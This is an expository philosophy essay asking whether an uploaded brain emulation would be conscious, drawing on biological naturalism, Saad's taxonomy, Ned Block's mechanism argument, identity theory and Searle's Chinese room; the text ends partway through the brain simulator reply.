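# Biology-centred physicalism and whether an uploaded mind would be conscious

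## What uploading is, and what biology-centred physicalism claims

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy the organisation of a person's brain into a computer, so that the person's mind, or something very like it, runs there as software. Nobody can do this yet, even for an insect. It interests philosophers partly because some people hope to use it to outlive their bodies, a hope that makes little sense if the software would feel nothing. Biology-centred physicalists hold that consciousness is a physical phenomenon that depends on the biology of brains or living bodies, so they think the software would probably feel nothing. On most versions of the view, an upload would talk, joke and reminisce just as the person did, but it would not be conscious.

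### Three procedures

The usual proposal for uploading is to scan the structure of a particular brain, construct a software model of it, and run the model on hardware good enough for it to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, takes this description from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for the field in 2008. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes one possible scan, in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it, and record layer by layer where the neurons lie and how they connect. This destroys the brain. Scanning a living brain would spare it, but Chalmers saw no prospect of the necessary technology soon. With either kind of scan, the result is a digital upload, which is a running simulation of one particular person's brain on a conventional digital computer.

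*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only matches a system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may capture her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there isn't one. A digital upload has to be an emulation in this sense. The chosen level of detail matters because a model that reproduces every neuron's firing may still leave out the chemistry inside the neuron.

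In the version of gradual replacement that Chalmers describes, a tiny robot attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, and then takes its place. This process repeats neuron by neuron through the whole brain while the person stays awake. The new parts might be silicon circuits in the skull, or processes in an outside computer that communicate with the remaining tissue by radio. In the radio version, the procedure can end with a digital upload like one produced by a scan.

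A living copy is a duplicate of a brain's organisation built from natural or synthetic living cells. Few people would call it an upload, but it is a useful control because it has the same organisation as the digital upload and is made of a different material. If the living copy would be conscious and the digital one would not, the difference is due to the material or to something only that material does. The closest things in today's laboratories are neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In *Consciousness without biology*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues against biological views, but he says that if they are right, organoids are better candidates for artificial consciousness than silicon machines.

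In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues say that neuroscientists have not yet recorded the activity of a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any organism. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and roughly half of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Wiring maps are further along. Complete ones exist for the worm and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. He was responding to popular videos in which a fly's wiring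 diagram seemed to play computer games, and he concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, still finds it plausible, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

### The vocabulary

Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave questions of consciousness out of their report. Engineers can do that, but anyone asking whether an upload would be conscious needs to define the word. Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably not to be the cup. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from intelligence, behaviour and self-report. A satnav, for example, navigates an unfamiliar city better than most drivers, but nobody supposes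 that it experiences anything.

Physicalism is the view that conscious experience is, or is wholly grounded in, physical states. For a physicalist, the pain of a toothache requires nothing more than the tooth, nerves and brain being in the right condition. The phrase "grounded in" allows for physicalists who doubt that the pain and the brain condition are strictly the same thing. Similarly, a football team's victory is not the same thing as any of its goals, but it consists only of the goals scored by each side.

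A substrate is the physical material that carries out a process. Wooden beads are the substrate of a sum on an abacus, and silicon is the substrate of the same sum on a pocket calculator.

Functionalists think that what a system does and how its parts interact determine its mental states, whatever it is made of. In chess, for example, a bottle cap can replace a missing bishop, and it is the bishop as long as the players move it as one. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. On this view, a computer running the right program would really feel, just as an abacus and a calculator really add. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) gives the familiar picture, in which the mind is software and the brain is the hardware it happens to run on. The two theses differ because not every function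 is a computation. A stomach's function is to break down food, which no program does.

Many recent authors call the opposing camp biological naturalism. In *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) defines it as the view that consciousness is essentially a property of some living organisms and therefore depends on its medium. This view overlaps heavily with biology-centred physicalism.

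### Conscious, or the same person?

Chalmers points out that asking whether you would survive uploading combines two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you.

Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be me. Suppose that I have a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. My duplicate is as conscious as I am, with experiences just like mine, but if someone kills me and spares the duplicate, I die. Hauskeller compares this to two copies of a book, which may have all the same words and still be two copies. So even a fully conscious upload might be a new person with my memories. Some philosophers hold that a person survives only as long as their brain or organism does. This theory can cause confusion because it also appeals to biology, but it concerns the survival of persons. Someone can accept it and still believe that uploads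 would have rich inner lives, as different people from the originals.

Biology-centred physicalism is a theory about consciousness, and its defenders and critics are arguing only about that. If an upload would not be conscious, the question of whether a person survives uploading is mostly settled too. Chalmers writes that if all that remains of a person is an upload with no capacity for consciousness, then arguably that person does not exist at all.

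Chalmers sorts answers to whether an upload would be conscious into two camps. Biological theorists hold that consciousness is "essentially biological", so an upload running on a machine with no biology in it cannot be conscious. Functionalist theorists hold that what matters is the pattern of causes and effects inside a system, and they see no obstacle to a machine with the right pattern being conscious. Chalmers thinks that if the functionalists are correct, uploads almost certainly can be conscious. He leans towards their view. He says nobody has any idea how neurons give rise to experience or how silicon could, and that without some principled difference between them, the default should be that both can.

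This seems fair as a point about explanation, but it is weaker as a point about evidence, because each of us can confirm that one brain is conscious, while nobody has confirmed that a chip is. Chalmers also offers an argument from gradual replacement. He explicitly assumes that a computer can reproduce the input and output behaviour of every relevant part of the brain. If a neuron does something that no computer can calculate, a digital upload cannot match the original.

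### Saad's family of views

"Essentially biological" can mean several things. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad (2024) distinguishes them mainly by using the notion of an experience's *base*. The base is a physical state that is enough for the experience, given the laws of nature, and that has no smaller part which would be enough by itself. The views differ over what the base is and how the experience relates to it.

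Under **biological reductionism**, the toothache is identical to a biological state, presumably a state of neurons, much as water is identical to H₂O.

Under **biological grounding physicalism**, the ache is distinct from the neural state but exists in virtue of it, just as the victory exists in virtue of the goals.

Both views accept **biological supervenience**, the claim that every experience has a biological base, whatever the exact relation between the experience and its base. Some dualists can accept this too. They think the ache is a fundamental addition to the physical world, which the laws of nature attach only to neural states. So a person can reject physicalism and still deny that computers feel.

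**Hybrid views** make the base partly biological. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely to its other parts, such as those for memory, speech and planning. One can read the neuronal version of the theory as adding a biological requirement, that neurons do the broadcasting. The ache would then need both the broadcast and the neurons, and a computer that broadcast the same information would meet only one of the two requirements. Saad adds in a note that Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, seems open to conscious AI, so the hybrid reading is possible but isn't the theory's official position.

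**Tethering views** leave biology out of the base. On these views, the ache depends only on a function, such as the broadcast, and would occur in anything that performed it, but the laws of physics and chemistry happen to allow only a functioning brain to perform it.

These theories are quite different, but each implies what Saad calls the biological requirement, the thesis that having an experience requires having a biological state. If the ache is a biological state, is grounded in one, or has a base that includes a biological part, then whoever has the ache has a biological state. If the base is a function that only brains can perform, then wherever the function occurs, a brain with biological states is performing it. The requirement is weaker than any of these theories. It leaves open what consciousness is, and it does not imply that any biological state is sufficient for experience.

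Biology-centred physicalism is also slightly different from the claim that consciousness depends on its substrate. Saad imagines that we live in a simulation and that our consciousness depends on the silicon of the computer running it. In that case, consciousness would depend on its substrate but not on biology.

By "requires", Saad means *nomic* necessity, or what must be so given the laws of nature in our world. Being able to imagine a silicon brain in pain, perhaps without contradiction, is therefore no objection to the biological requirement, just as being able to imagine faster-than-light travel doesn't show that our laws allow it. A biological dualist can accept that computers feel in worlds with other laws. On Saad's wording even a reductionist can, since the thesis covers only the experiences that our own laws allow. This is no comfort to someone about to have their brain sliced,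 because whether they wake up as software depends on the laws we have. The requirement also doesn't concern engineering, since the laws of nature may well permit machines that nobody will ever be able to afford.

Saad doesn't argue in the paper that the requirement is true. But a reader of his forum post *A biological crux for AI consciousness* asked why it deserves more attention than, for instance, the claim that consciousness requires a temperature between 30 and 50 °C. He replied that the motivation is empirical, because in the cases we know about, fine differences in experience seem to go systematically and directly with biological differences. This is better evidence than there is for the temperature claim, given that some animals live outside that range, but it is limited evidence about uploads. In a human brain, a change in the neurons is normally also a change in what the neurons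 are doing, so the human data fit "experience follows the biology" and "experience follows the function" about equally well. Saad makes the same point about neural correlates of consciousness. A digital upload would preserve the function without the biology, but its claim to be conscious would not settle the matter, since both sides expect it to make that claim.

### The core argument

With the requirement in hand, the case against the digital upload is short.

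1. Under the laws of our world, a system is conscious only if it has biological states.
2. A digital upload has no biological states.
3. Therefore a digital upload is not conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to deny step 1 or step 2.

Most critics dispute step 1. Chalmers imagines a person's neurons being gradually replaced by artificial ones that keep everything working as before, and finds it incredible that the person's experience would suddenly vanish or fade away unnoticed. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, argues that sophisticated behaviour has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe, in many kinds of material, and that it would be strangely lucky if only our kind, or a few kinds, came with experience. Strictly, this counts against requiring *our* biology, since evolved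 aliens would presumably be alive in some sense. Schwitzgebel claims that once we allow some flexibility in the substrate, the biological theorist must explain why it doesn't extend to chips. Dung argues that if we lived alongside silicon beings who shared our behaviour and the broad organisation of our minds, we would feel compelled to treat them as conscious. He thinks that an ideal science of consciousness would reach the same conclusion, and that since we can foresee this, we should adjust our beliefs now. A biological theorist will reply that any perfect imitation of a conscious being would compel us in this way. Dung's argument therefore depends mainly on his claim about ideal science, which is much harder to check.

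Step 2 is a plain fact about computers if "biological" means "made of living cells". It is harder to defend once we ask what matters about living cells. Saad notes that some philosophers, including William Lycan and Daniel Dennett, see no sharp line between the biological and the functional, because biology is itself functional at some level of organisation. An upload that copied the brain at that level might then have the states that the biological theorist requires. The natural reply, which John Searle made famous, is that a computer only simulates such states rather than duplicating them.

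Someone can also accept the conclusion but reject step 1. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even a computational functionalist can deny that digital machines could be conscious, if the computation that matters has to be analog. This functionalist would agree with a biological theorist that the upload isn't conscious, but they would disagree about whether an analog machine with no living parts could be.

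The argument supports fewer conclusions about the other two procedures. A living copy has biological states, so step 2 does not apply to it. The copy might still not be conscious, because the requirement is only a necessary condition, but the argument gives no reason to think so. In gradual replacement, the brain keeps *some* biological states until the last neuron is gone, and the requirement alone doesn't determine what happens to consciousness along the way. To say when consciousness ends, a biological theorist has to specify which biological states matter and how many of them a person can lose.

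Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists by whether they think the loss of consciousness would show in an upload's behaviour. Some think that computers built along familiar lines can never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal, because those abilities depend on something the computers lack, such as metabolism. On that view, a digital upload that carries on exactly as before is impossible, and real attempts to make one would visibly fail. Others think that computers may match all of those abilities and still feel nothing, because they lack some low-level process. Only this second group predicts the undetected loss of consciousness that makes uploading frightening. Schwitzgebel sees a problem with their position. If two creatures can learn, talk and plan equally well while only one of them is conscious, then consciousness seems to have no important psychological role. He allows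 that this may be so, but thinks it needs an argument.

### Why most accounts predict the loss, and not all

A blog post on the neuroscientist Anil Seth's work, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, borrows from Dung a template for arguments of this kind: only living systems can have some feature F; F is necessary for consciousness; so only living systems can be conscious. If F is a particular reaction in a particular kind of cell, computers certainly lack it, but it is hard to show that consciousness requires it. A more general description makes F a more believable requirement, but some machine may then meet it.

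Several theorists knowingly take the more general option. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that consciousness may require a biological *style* of computation, which is hybrid, tied to the system's use of energy, and impossible to divide into neat layers the way engineers separate software from hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that they do not restrict this to carbon-based life, and that a non-biological system with the same properties could qualify. Seth, according to the same blog post, is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". *From cacophony to hierarchy* also says that a system with a different substrate might, in principle, have the causal powers that biological naturalists appeal to.

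None of this gives much support to the idea that a digital upload would be conscious. The machines that these authors think could be conscious are unusual, and a brain simulation on an ordinary computer is still excluded. It could qualify only on a milder reading of the view. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* recommends this reading, which treats biology as a guide to the kinds of information processing that matter for consciousness, not as a rival to computational functionalism. If the processing is what matters and an upload does it, there is no longer any reason to expect the upload to feel nothing.

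Saad finds it odd that philosophers sympathetic to biological reductionism, including Ned Block, Christopher Hill, David Lewis and David Papineau, have occasionally allowed for consciousness in non-biological systems, because a theory that identifies experiences with brain states seems the least flexible about what can be conscious.

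## Identity theory and Ned Block's case for the brain's own mechanisms

The classic version of biological reductionism is the type identity theory, which the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s. They held that an experience is a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. Lightning and the discharge are one event, which people had named long before anyone knew what it was. The discharge doesn't cause the lightning, and the lightning isn't something extra that accompanies it.

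The word "type" means that the theory identifies kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. According to the theory, toothache is a single kind of brain state in everyone who has it. The weaker claim that every particular toothache is some physical event would allow a person's toothache to be a neural event and a robot's to be an electronic one.

For a long time the stock example of such a state was the firing of C-fibres, nerve fibres that carry pain signals. The philosopher Ned Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, calls that example neurologically ridiculous. He instead uses a proposal about vision from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, which involves a type of oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Suppose that the way orange looks to people is identical to that oscillation. We can then reach a verdict on a digital upload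 in three steps.

1. The experience of orange is a certain oscillation in the cells of the cortex and thalamus.
2. Nothing can occur without itself, so where there is no such oscillation, there is no experience of orange.
3. A computer running an upload has no cortex or thalamus, so the upload never has the experience of orange.

The upload would still sort oranges from lemons and might have opinions about food. But by the same argument, it would have none of the kinds of experience that people have.

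Smart's main reason for identifying experiences with brain processes was simplicity. If experiences were something more than brain processes, science would need special laws to link each experience to its process, and those laws would explain nothing else. An identity needs no such laws. This is a decent argument against dualism, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an uploaded mind would be conscious, because a functionalist who identifies experiences with functional states also avoids the extra laws.

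Many people also find it hard to see how a feeling could be an oscillation. Block answers that we can have two very different concepts of the same thing. Someone with a cramp can think of it as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction, or can attend to the feeling and think "this thing in my leg", and both thoughts are about the same cramp. Similarly, a neuroscientist's concept and a sufferer's concept might refer to a single brain state. Block thinks this removes one puzzle but leaves another, because nobody can yet say why a given pair of concepts refers to the same state. He compares our position to that of physicists before Einstein who heard that mass is energy.

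### Octopuses, Martians and corkscrews

The most influential objection to the identity theory is the multiple-realisation objection, which Hilary Putnam made in 1967. He took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. If pain is one kind of physical and chemical state, human and octopus brains must both be capable of that state, and so must the brain of any Martian that feels pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He proposed that all these creatures share a state with a certain role. Damage causes it, and it makes the creature try to get away. Block, who once made the objection himself with Jerry Fodor, illustrates it with arithmetic. If a brain, which isn't electronic, can add 2, then adding 2 can't be an electronic state.

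If the objection works, it seems to allow for conscious uploads, since silicon might support mental states too. But octopus neurons signal to one another with chemicals much as ours do, so octopus pain is evidence only that pain can occur in a differently arranged nervous system. The Martian would be evidence for a broader claim, but it is hypothetical.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question whether even the real cases count. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that philosophers have been far too quick to see one state realised in two ways, because any two things differ somehow. They require four things:

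1. Under one scientific classification, the two systems belong to the same kind.
2. Under another, they belong to different kinds.
3. The features that separate them under the second classification are among the features that make them alike under the first.
4. The difference between them isn't merely the sort of variation that already exists within the shared kind.

Corkscrews illustrate the third condition. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design get the cork out in the same way, despite the different metals. A waiter's corkscrew with a single lever and a corkscrew with two wings work differently. The fourth condition handles cases such as two people whose eyes contain slightly different light-sensitive pigments. They see colours slightly differently, so the pigments aren't two ways of producing the same vision.

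Many supposed examples of new kinds of realiser look weaker by this standard. Neuroscientists once rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets learned to see with it. The rerouted tissue developed some of the structure of ordinary visual cortex, so it was less different than it first seemed. The ferrets also saw less sharply than normal ones, so the match in function was less exact.

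This is a good defence of the identity theory against Putnam, but it is not evidence that uploads would feel nothing. Polger and Shapiro show that there are fewer known cases of multiple realisation than people assumed, and those cases are all animals. An accurate upload would be a much clearer example, at least for memory and planning, because transistors and neurons contribute to those functions in plainly different ways. For experience, though, their first condition requires that the upload and the person both be in pain, and whether an upload could be in pain is the question in dispute.

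### Roles and realisers

Block's later work starts from a distinction between a role and its realiser. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realiser is whatever physically fills it. One of Block's examples is a sleeping pill. A pill is "dormitive" if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property and being a sedating antihistamine is another, so the two kinds of pill share a role but have different realisers.

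Some barbiturates also control epileptic seizures, but antihistamines don't. Knowing that both pills put people to sleep doesn't tell us whether either controls seizures, because that depends on the pill's chemistry. Functionalists think that being in pain is like being dormitive, but Block thinks that consciousness may be more like the effect on seizures. If so, there could be "ersatz" pain, a state that does everything pain does in a creature's mental life but doesn't hurt.

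For a computing system, the role is the computation, and the realiser is the machinery that carries it out, such as an abacus or a calculator. Block said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in January 2026 that the question is whether the computations involved in consciousness need a particular kind of machinery.

Block thinks the mechanism matters, rather than the particular material. In the same conversation he contrasted his view with that of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who in Block's telling thinks the material matters. Neurons fire by moving certain ions, such as potassium and calcium, but Block allows that other ions might do, and that there may even be "some silicon way of doing it". His version of the biological view therefore would not automatically exclude an artificial brain, but it would exclude one that reproduced the brain's computations by a completely different mechanism,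 as a digital upload does.

### The evidence from comb jellies

Block makes this case in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared online in 2025 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. He argues that most scientific theories of consciousness assume without justification that only the computations matter. He wants researchers to take seriously the possibility that consciousness also depends on *subcomputational* mechanisms, the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations.

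Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. Within a neuron, a signal travels electrically. At most junctions between neurons, the cell releases a chemical that drifts across a tiny gap and triggers or suppresses an electrical signal in the next cell. This constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals looks like a roundabout way to send a message, and computer chips don't do it.

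Block's evidence that electrochemical signalling matters comes from comb jellies (ctenophores), which are soft, transparent sea animals. During at least one stage of life, a comb jelly's nervous system is entirely electrical except where it connects to sense organs and the parts that produce movement. Results from 2023 suggested that comb jellies were the first to branch off from all other animals. The lineages that led to insects, octopuses and mammals have electrochemical nervous systems, and they include every animal that people seriously consider conscious. Block concludes that electrochemical signalling led to complex animals and purely electrical signalling did not.

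The evidence is thin. Block told Carroll that newer findings may count against some of the 2023 results and that the matter is in flux. He also called comb jellies an evolutionary dead end, but they have survived for more than half a billion years. His argument depends on the narrower claim that they never gave rise to animals with complex brains. Even if that's true, they are only one lineage, and it differs from ours in many ways besides its synapses.

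The larger problem is that chemical junctions may simply be good for computing, an obvious explanation that doesn't involve consciousness. Block considers two likely benefits, inhibition (one neuron quieting another) and learning. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, he grants that some electrical junctions can also inhibit, while learning in living brains does need chemical ones. But software can do both without chemistry, so if those benefits made complex animals possible, a digital upload would have them too. The comb jellies therefore give hardly any reason to think that chemistry makes animals feel, though they give some reason to think it helped clever animals evolve.

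Block acknowledges that he is far from a finished theory. He described the electrochemical idea to Carroll as "just a speculation", and he ends the paper by calling for a breakthrough that would explain why biology matters, if it does. According to SelfAwarePatterns' summary, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau responded by asking what the mechanism is. This is a fair complaint, though functionalists have no mechanism to offer either.

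The paper is more persuasive on how people decide which creatures are conscious. Everyone has to extrapolate from humans, and Block points out two ways to do it. People who extrapolate from human computations will think a sophisticated computer is more likely to be conscious than an ant, while those who extrapolate from the underlying mechanisms will favour the ant, because its neurons work much as ours do, however little it understands. SelfAwarePatterns objects that this underrates the computing in an ant's brain, which neuroscientists study in its own right. The objection narrows the gap between the two rankings but doesn't close it. A digital upload has about as much of the human computation as anything could have and none of the mechanism, so whether people judge it conscious depends almost entirely on which way they extrapolate.

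### The harder problem

Block argued in 2002 that a physicalist has no clear means of finding out which way of extrapolating is right. He called this the *harder problem*, in contrast to the "hard problem" of explaining why a brain state feels the way it does, or feels like anything.

Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. He calls a being like this a superficial functional isomorph of us. Its inner states cause one another and its behaviour in all the ways that common sense associates with beliefs, desires and pains, but it is physically nothing like us. Block asks whether such a being is conscious.

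When another human being winces as I do, the best explanation is that she hurts as I do, because the same machinery makes us both wince. The android Data also winces, but we already know that something quite different makes him do it, so his behaviour is no longer good evidence of a shared inner cause. It doesn't follow that he feels nothing. Function and biology occur together in humans, so the human evidence can't show which of them pain depends on. Opening Data up wouldn't settle the question, because we already know he is full of electronics.

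Block's physicalist assumes, until shown otherwise, that two creatures with the same experience share something that science can describe. Data and a human share nothing relevant except the commonsense role, so the assumption favours the conclusion that Data does not have our experiences. This puts the physicalist in a particularly awkward position, because nobody has discovered anything about Data that supports that conclusion.

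Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that "conscious" just means having the right functions. For them, once we know how Data works, there is no further question about whether he is conscious. Block thinks there is a further fact, and anyone who worries that an upload might have the right functions but not be conscious agrees with him on this.

Block's physicalist has less reason to deny consciousness to an upload than to Data. Besides the commonsense role that Data shares with us, an upload reproduces the pattern of interaction among a person's neurons. That pattern is a matter for science, and Block counts a functionalism based on neuropsychology among the theories still open to his physicalist. Whether the upload is conscious is just as uncertain, though, because its mechanisms still differ from the person's, and nobody has observed consciousness with the neural pattern but without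 the biological mechanisms, or the reverse.

A strict identity theorist expects the upload to lack every human experience, while Block's position implies only a risk of that loss. Block told Carroll that he knows of no reason to favour computational properties over subcomputational ones as the basis for extrapolating, and that if he had to give probabilities, they would be 50% each. An upload on an ordinary computer would then have roughly an even chance of consciousness at best, and less if it fails to reproduce the computations that matter. *AI and Consciousness* lists Block among theorists who regard AI consciousness as a far-distant prospect, if it is possible at all, but the probabilities he gave Carroll are much less pessimistic.

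Observing uploads further might not help show whether they are conscious. The most promising test Block could suggest to Carroll was to train an AI on text with nothing written from a first-person point of view, and see whether it developed such a point of view anyway. An upload could never take this test, because it starts out as a copy of somebody who has been talking about their own experiences since early childhood.

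### Whether every realiser is a role

Block's position depends on a distinction between roles and realisers that can look arbitrary. The chemical junction between two neurons, for example, realises a step in a computation, but it also has a role of its own, which is to release a certain chemical when the voltage changes and stop when the voltage drops. The proteins that release the chemical realise that role, and they have roles too. SelfAwarePatterns argues that every realiser fills some lower-level role, so Block's real disagreement with functionalists is about which level matters. If so, a functionalist could accept his whole case and add more detail to the simulation.

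Block replied that if we keep asking what carries out each process, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless physics itself is made of information, as the physicist John Wheeler suggested with his slogan "it from bit". Carroll raised a related worry, that any physical process might count as a computation if we use the word broadly enough. Block answered that even if a machine could compute everything the brain does, it would not follow that running the computation preserves everything about the brain. A computer can go through all the calculations that describe a liquid freezing into a crystalline solid without anything in the computer freezing. He thinks reasoning may well be different, because a machine that carries out the steps of reasoning is arguably reasoning. We don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

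This is a good answer to *computational* functionalism, but a weaker one to functionalism in the broad sense, because a functional role need not be a computation. Physics describes even an ion's electric charge by what it attracts and repels. A functionalist can therefore agree that electrochemical signalling is necessary for consciousness, and say that it is necessary because of what it does. I think Block's own concessions push him towards this position. He allows different ions, and possibly silicon, as long as the mechanism is similar, and it's hard to say what makes two mechanisms similar except that their parts affect one another in similar ways.

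This may matter less to someone thinking about uploading than to philosophers. If the required role belongs to real electrochemical parts, an ordinary computer doesn't fill it, whatever we call the theory. Adding molecular detail to the software would change which calculations the computer does, but a chip switching transistors would still do them.

*The case for neurons* describes the usual view that whether an AI is conscious depends only on facts at the computational level and above. If Block's alternative is right, those facts aren't enough to determine whether an upload is conscious. The same software might be conscious on one machine and not on another, so a customer would need to ask about the hardware as well as the scan.

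### What identity theorists concede

The three-step argument about orange shows that the upload lacks *our* experiences, but not that it has none. As Saad points out, human experiences could match human brain states perfectly even if some machines were conscious because of silicon states that no human could have. An upload might then have kinds of experience that nobody had ever had before, while sincerely telling its family that everything feels normal. To rule this out, an identity theorist must also claim that every experience is identical to a biological state, which the human evidence doesn't establish.

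In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind, whose pain is the swelling of many small cavities in its feet. Lewis thought the Martian feels pain, and he kept the identity theory by applying it separately to each population. In humans, pain is whatever brain state fills the pain role, and in Martians it is the swelling. By the same reasoning, pain in a population of uploads would be whatever electronic state filled that role, and the uploads would feel it.

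Lewis's theory is therefore an identity theory that has the same implications for uploads as functionalism, at least once there are enough uploads to count as a population. The first upload is a harder case. It can be in pain if it counts as the first member of a new population, but not if it counts as an unusual human, because it lacks the state that is pain for humans. It seems wrong that whether someone is in pain should depend on how we group them with others, and this is a reason to doubt Lewis's way of allowing that the Martian can be in pain.

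David Papineau makes a different concession in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). He argues that our concepts of experience are vague, so there may be no fact about whether they apply to a being with our organisation and a silicon brain. On this view, the question of whether a person's upload will feel anything might have no answer, just as there is no exact number of hairs a man must lose to be bald. Block thinks there is an answer but that we may be unable to reach it. Saad locates Christopher Hill's concession in *Sensations* (1991), a book defending the identity theory.

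### The three procedures

A strict identity theorist holds that every experience is a biological state, and so denies that a digital upload is conscious. Lewis's version of identity theory allows that an upload could be conscious. On Block's version, the chances are about even or somewhat worse if the upload runs on ordinary hardware.

The living copy should be conscious on all of these views, provided that its cells are enough like ours. It has the same kinds of brain state as the original, so an identity theorist would count it as conscious. It also shares both the computations and the mechanisms, so Block's two ways of extrapolating lead to the same conclusion. An identity theorist would be less certain about synthetic cells with unusual chemistry, because they would have to decide how different a brain state can be before it belongs to another kind. This is less of a problem for Block,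 who already accepts that other ions might work.

If a brain is replaced gradually, the outcome depends on what the replacement parts are like. Suppose each artificial neuron is a silicon circuit that computes when to fire and sends the result by radio. According to the strict identity theory, each kind of experience would disappear once the brain state it is identical to became impossible. If the engineers began with the visual system, the person might lose all visual experience while still tasting coffee and describing the view from the window. Defenders of uploading find this incredible, and Block replies that their argument from neuron replacement begs the question. If the artificial neurons instead released real neurotransmitters and responded to them, much of the electrochemical mechanism would survive, and Block would have far less reason to expect a loss of experience. An identity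 theorist might still expect one if the relevant brain states require living cells.

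## John Searle's claim that simulating a brain does not reproduce its causal powers

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made famous examples like Block's, in which a computer simulates a liquid freezing although nothing inside the computer freezes. Searle drew a stronger conclusion from such examples than Block does, because he was sure that no program could produce a mind just by running.

Searle called his own view biological naturalism, a name that Anil Seth now uses for the different view that only living systems are conscious. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle says that processes among neurons cause conscious states, and that those states are higher-level features of the brain. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, answering a review from March 1990, he illustrates how a brain could cause one of its own features by comparing consciousness to the solidity of a table.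 The behaviour of the molecules makes the table solid, but its solidity is a feature of the table, not a further object that the molecules produce.

Searle's (1990) *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* uses thirst as an example from physiology. It describes how a small protein fragment called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and how this causes at least some kinds of thirst. Closer To Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism* lists materialism as well as dualism among the positions he rejects, because he thought that nobody could fully describe a feeling in third-person terms. But his letter calls consciousness a higher-level *physical* feature of the brain, which makes him a physicalist in the broad sense.

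### The Chinese room

Searle argued against a thesis he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally has a mind because of that program. To test this, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to identify the symbols he receives by their shape alone and to choose which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking him questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that the program can't give a computer any understanding of Chinese either, since the computer has nothing that he lacks.

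*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Searle's argument as probably the most discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test. Many critics reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

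This answer is weaker than it looks, because something can be true of a part of a person, such as the weight of a kidney, without being true of the person. In the interview *John Searle*, Almond (2009) pointed out to Searle that the man might name one political party if asked in English how he would vote, and another if asked in Chinese. That is at least some reason to speak of two minds. Searle called the idea a desperate manoeuvre because the supposed Chinese speaker has no more means of attaching meanings to the symbols than the man has, but his critics deny that premise. Daniel Dennett makes a related complaint in The New York Review of Books. Searle had written to him that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain, and Dennett replied that nobody supposes they do, because the claim is about the whole system.

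Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding, which is different from consciousness. Feeling an itch, for example, doesn't require understanding what a symbol means. Even if Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to understand Chinese, it takes a further argument to show that running a program can't make anything feel an itch.

### The brain simulator reply

One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, describes something very like a digital upload. Suppose the program simulates every neuron firing at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the story and answers the questions. On this view, if we deny that the machine understands Chinese, we would also have to deny that she does.

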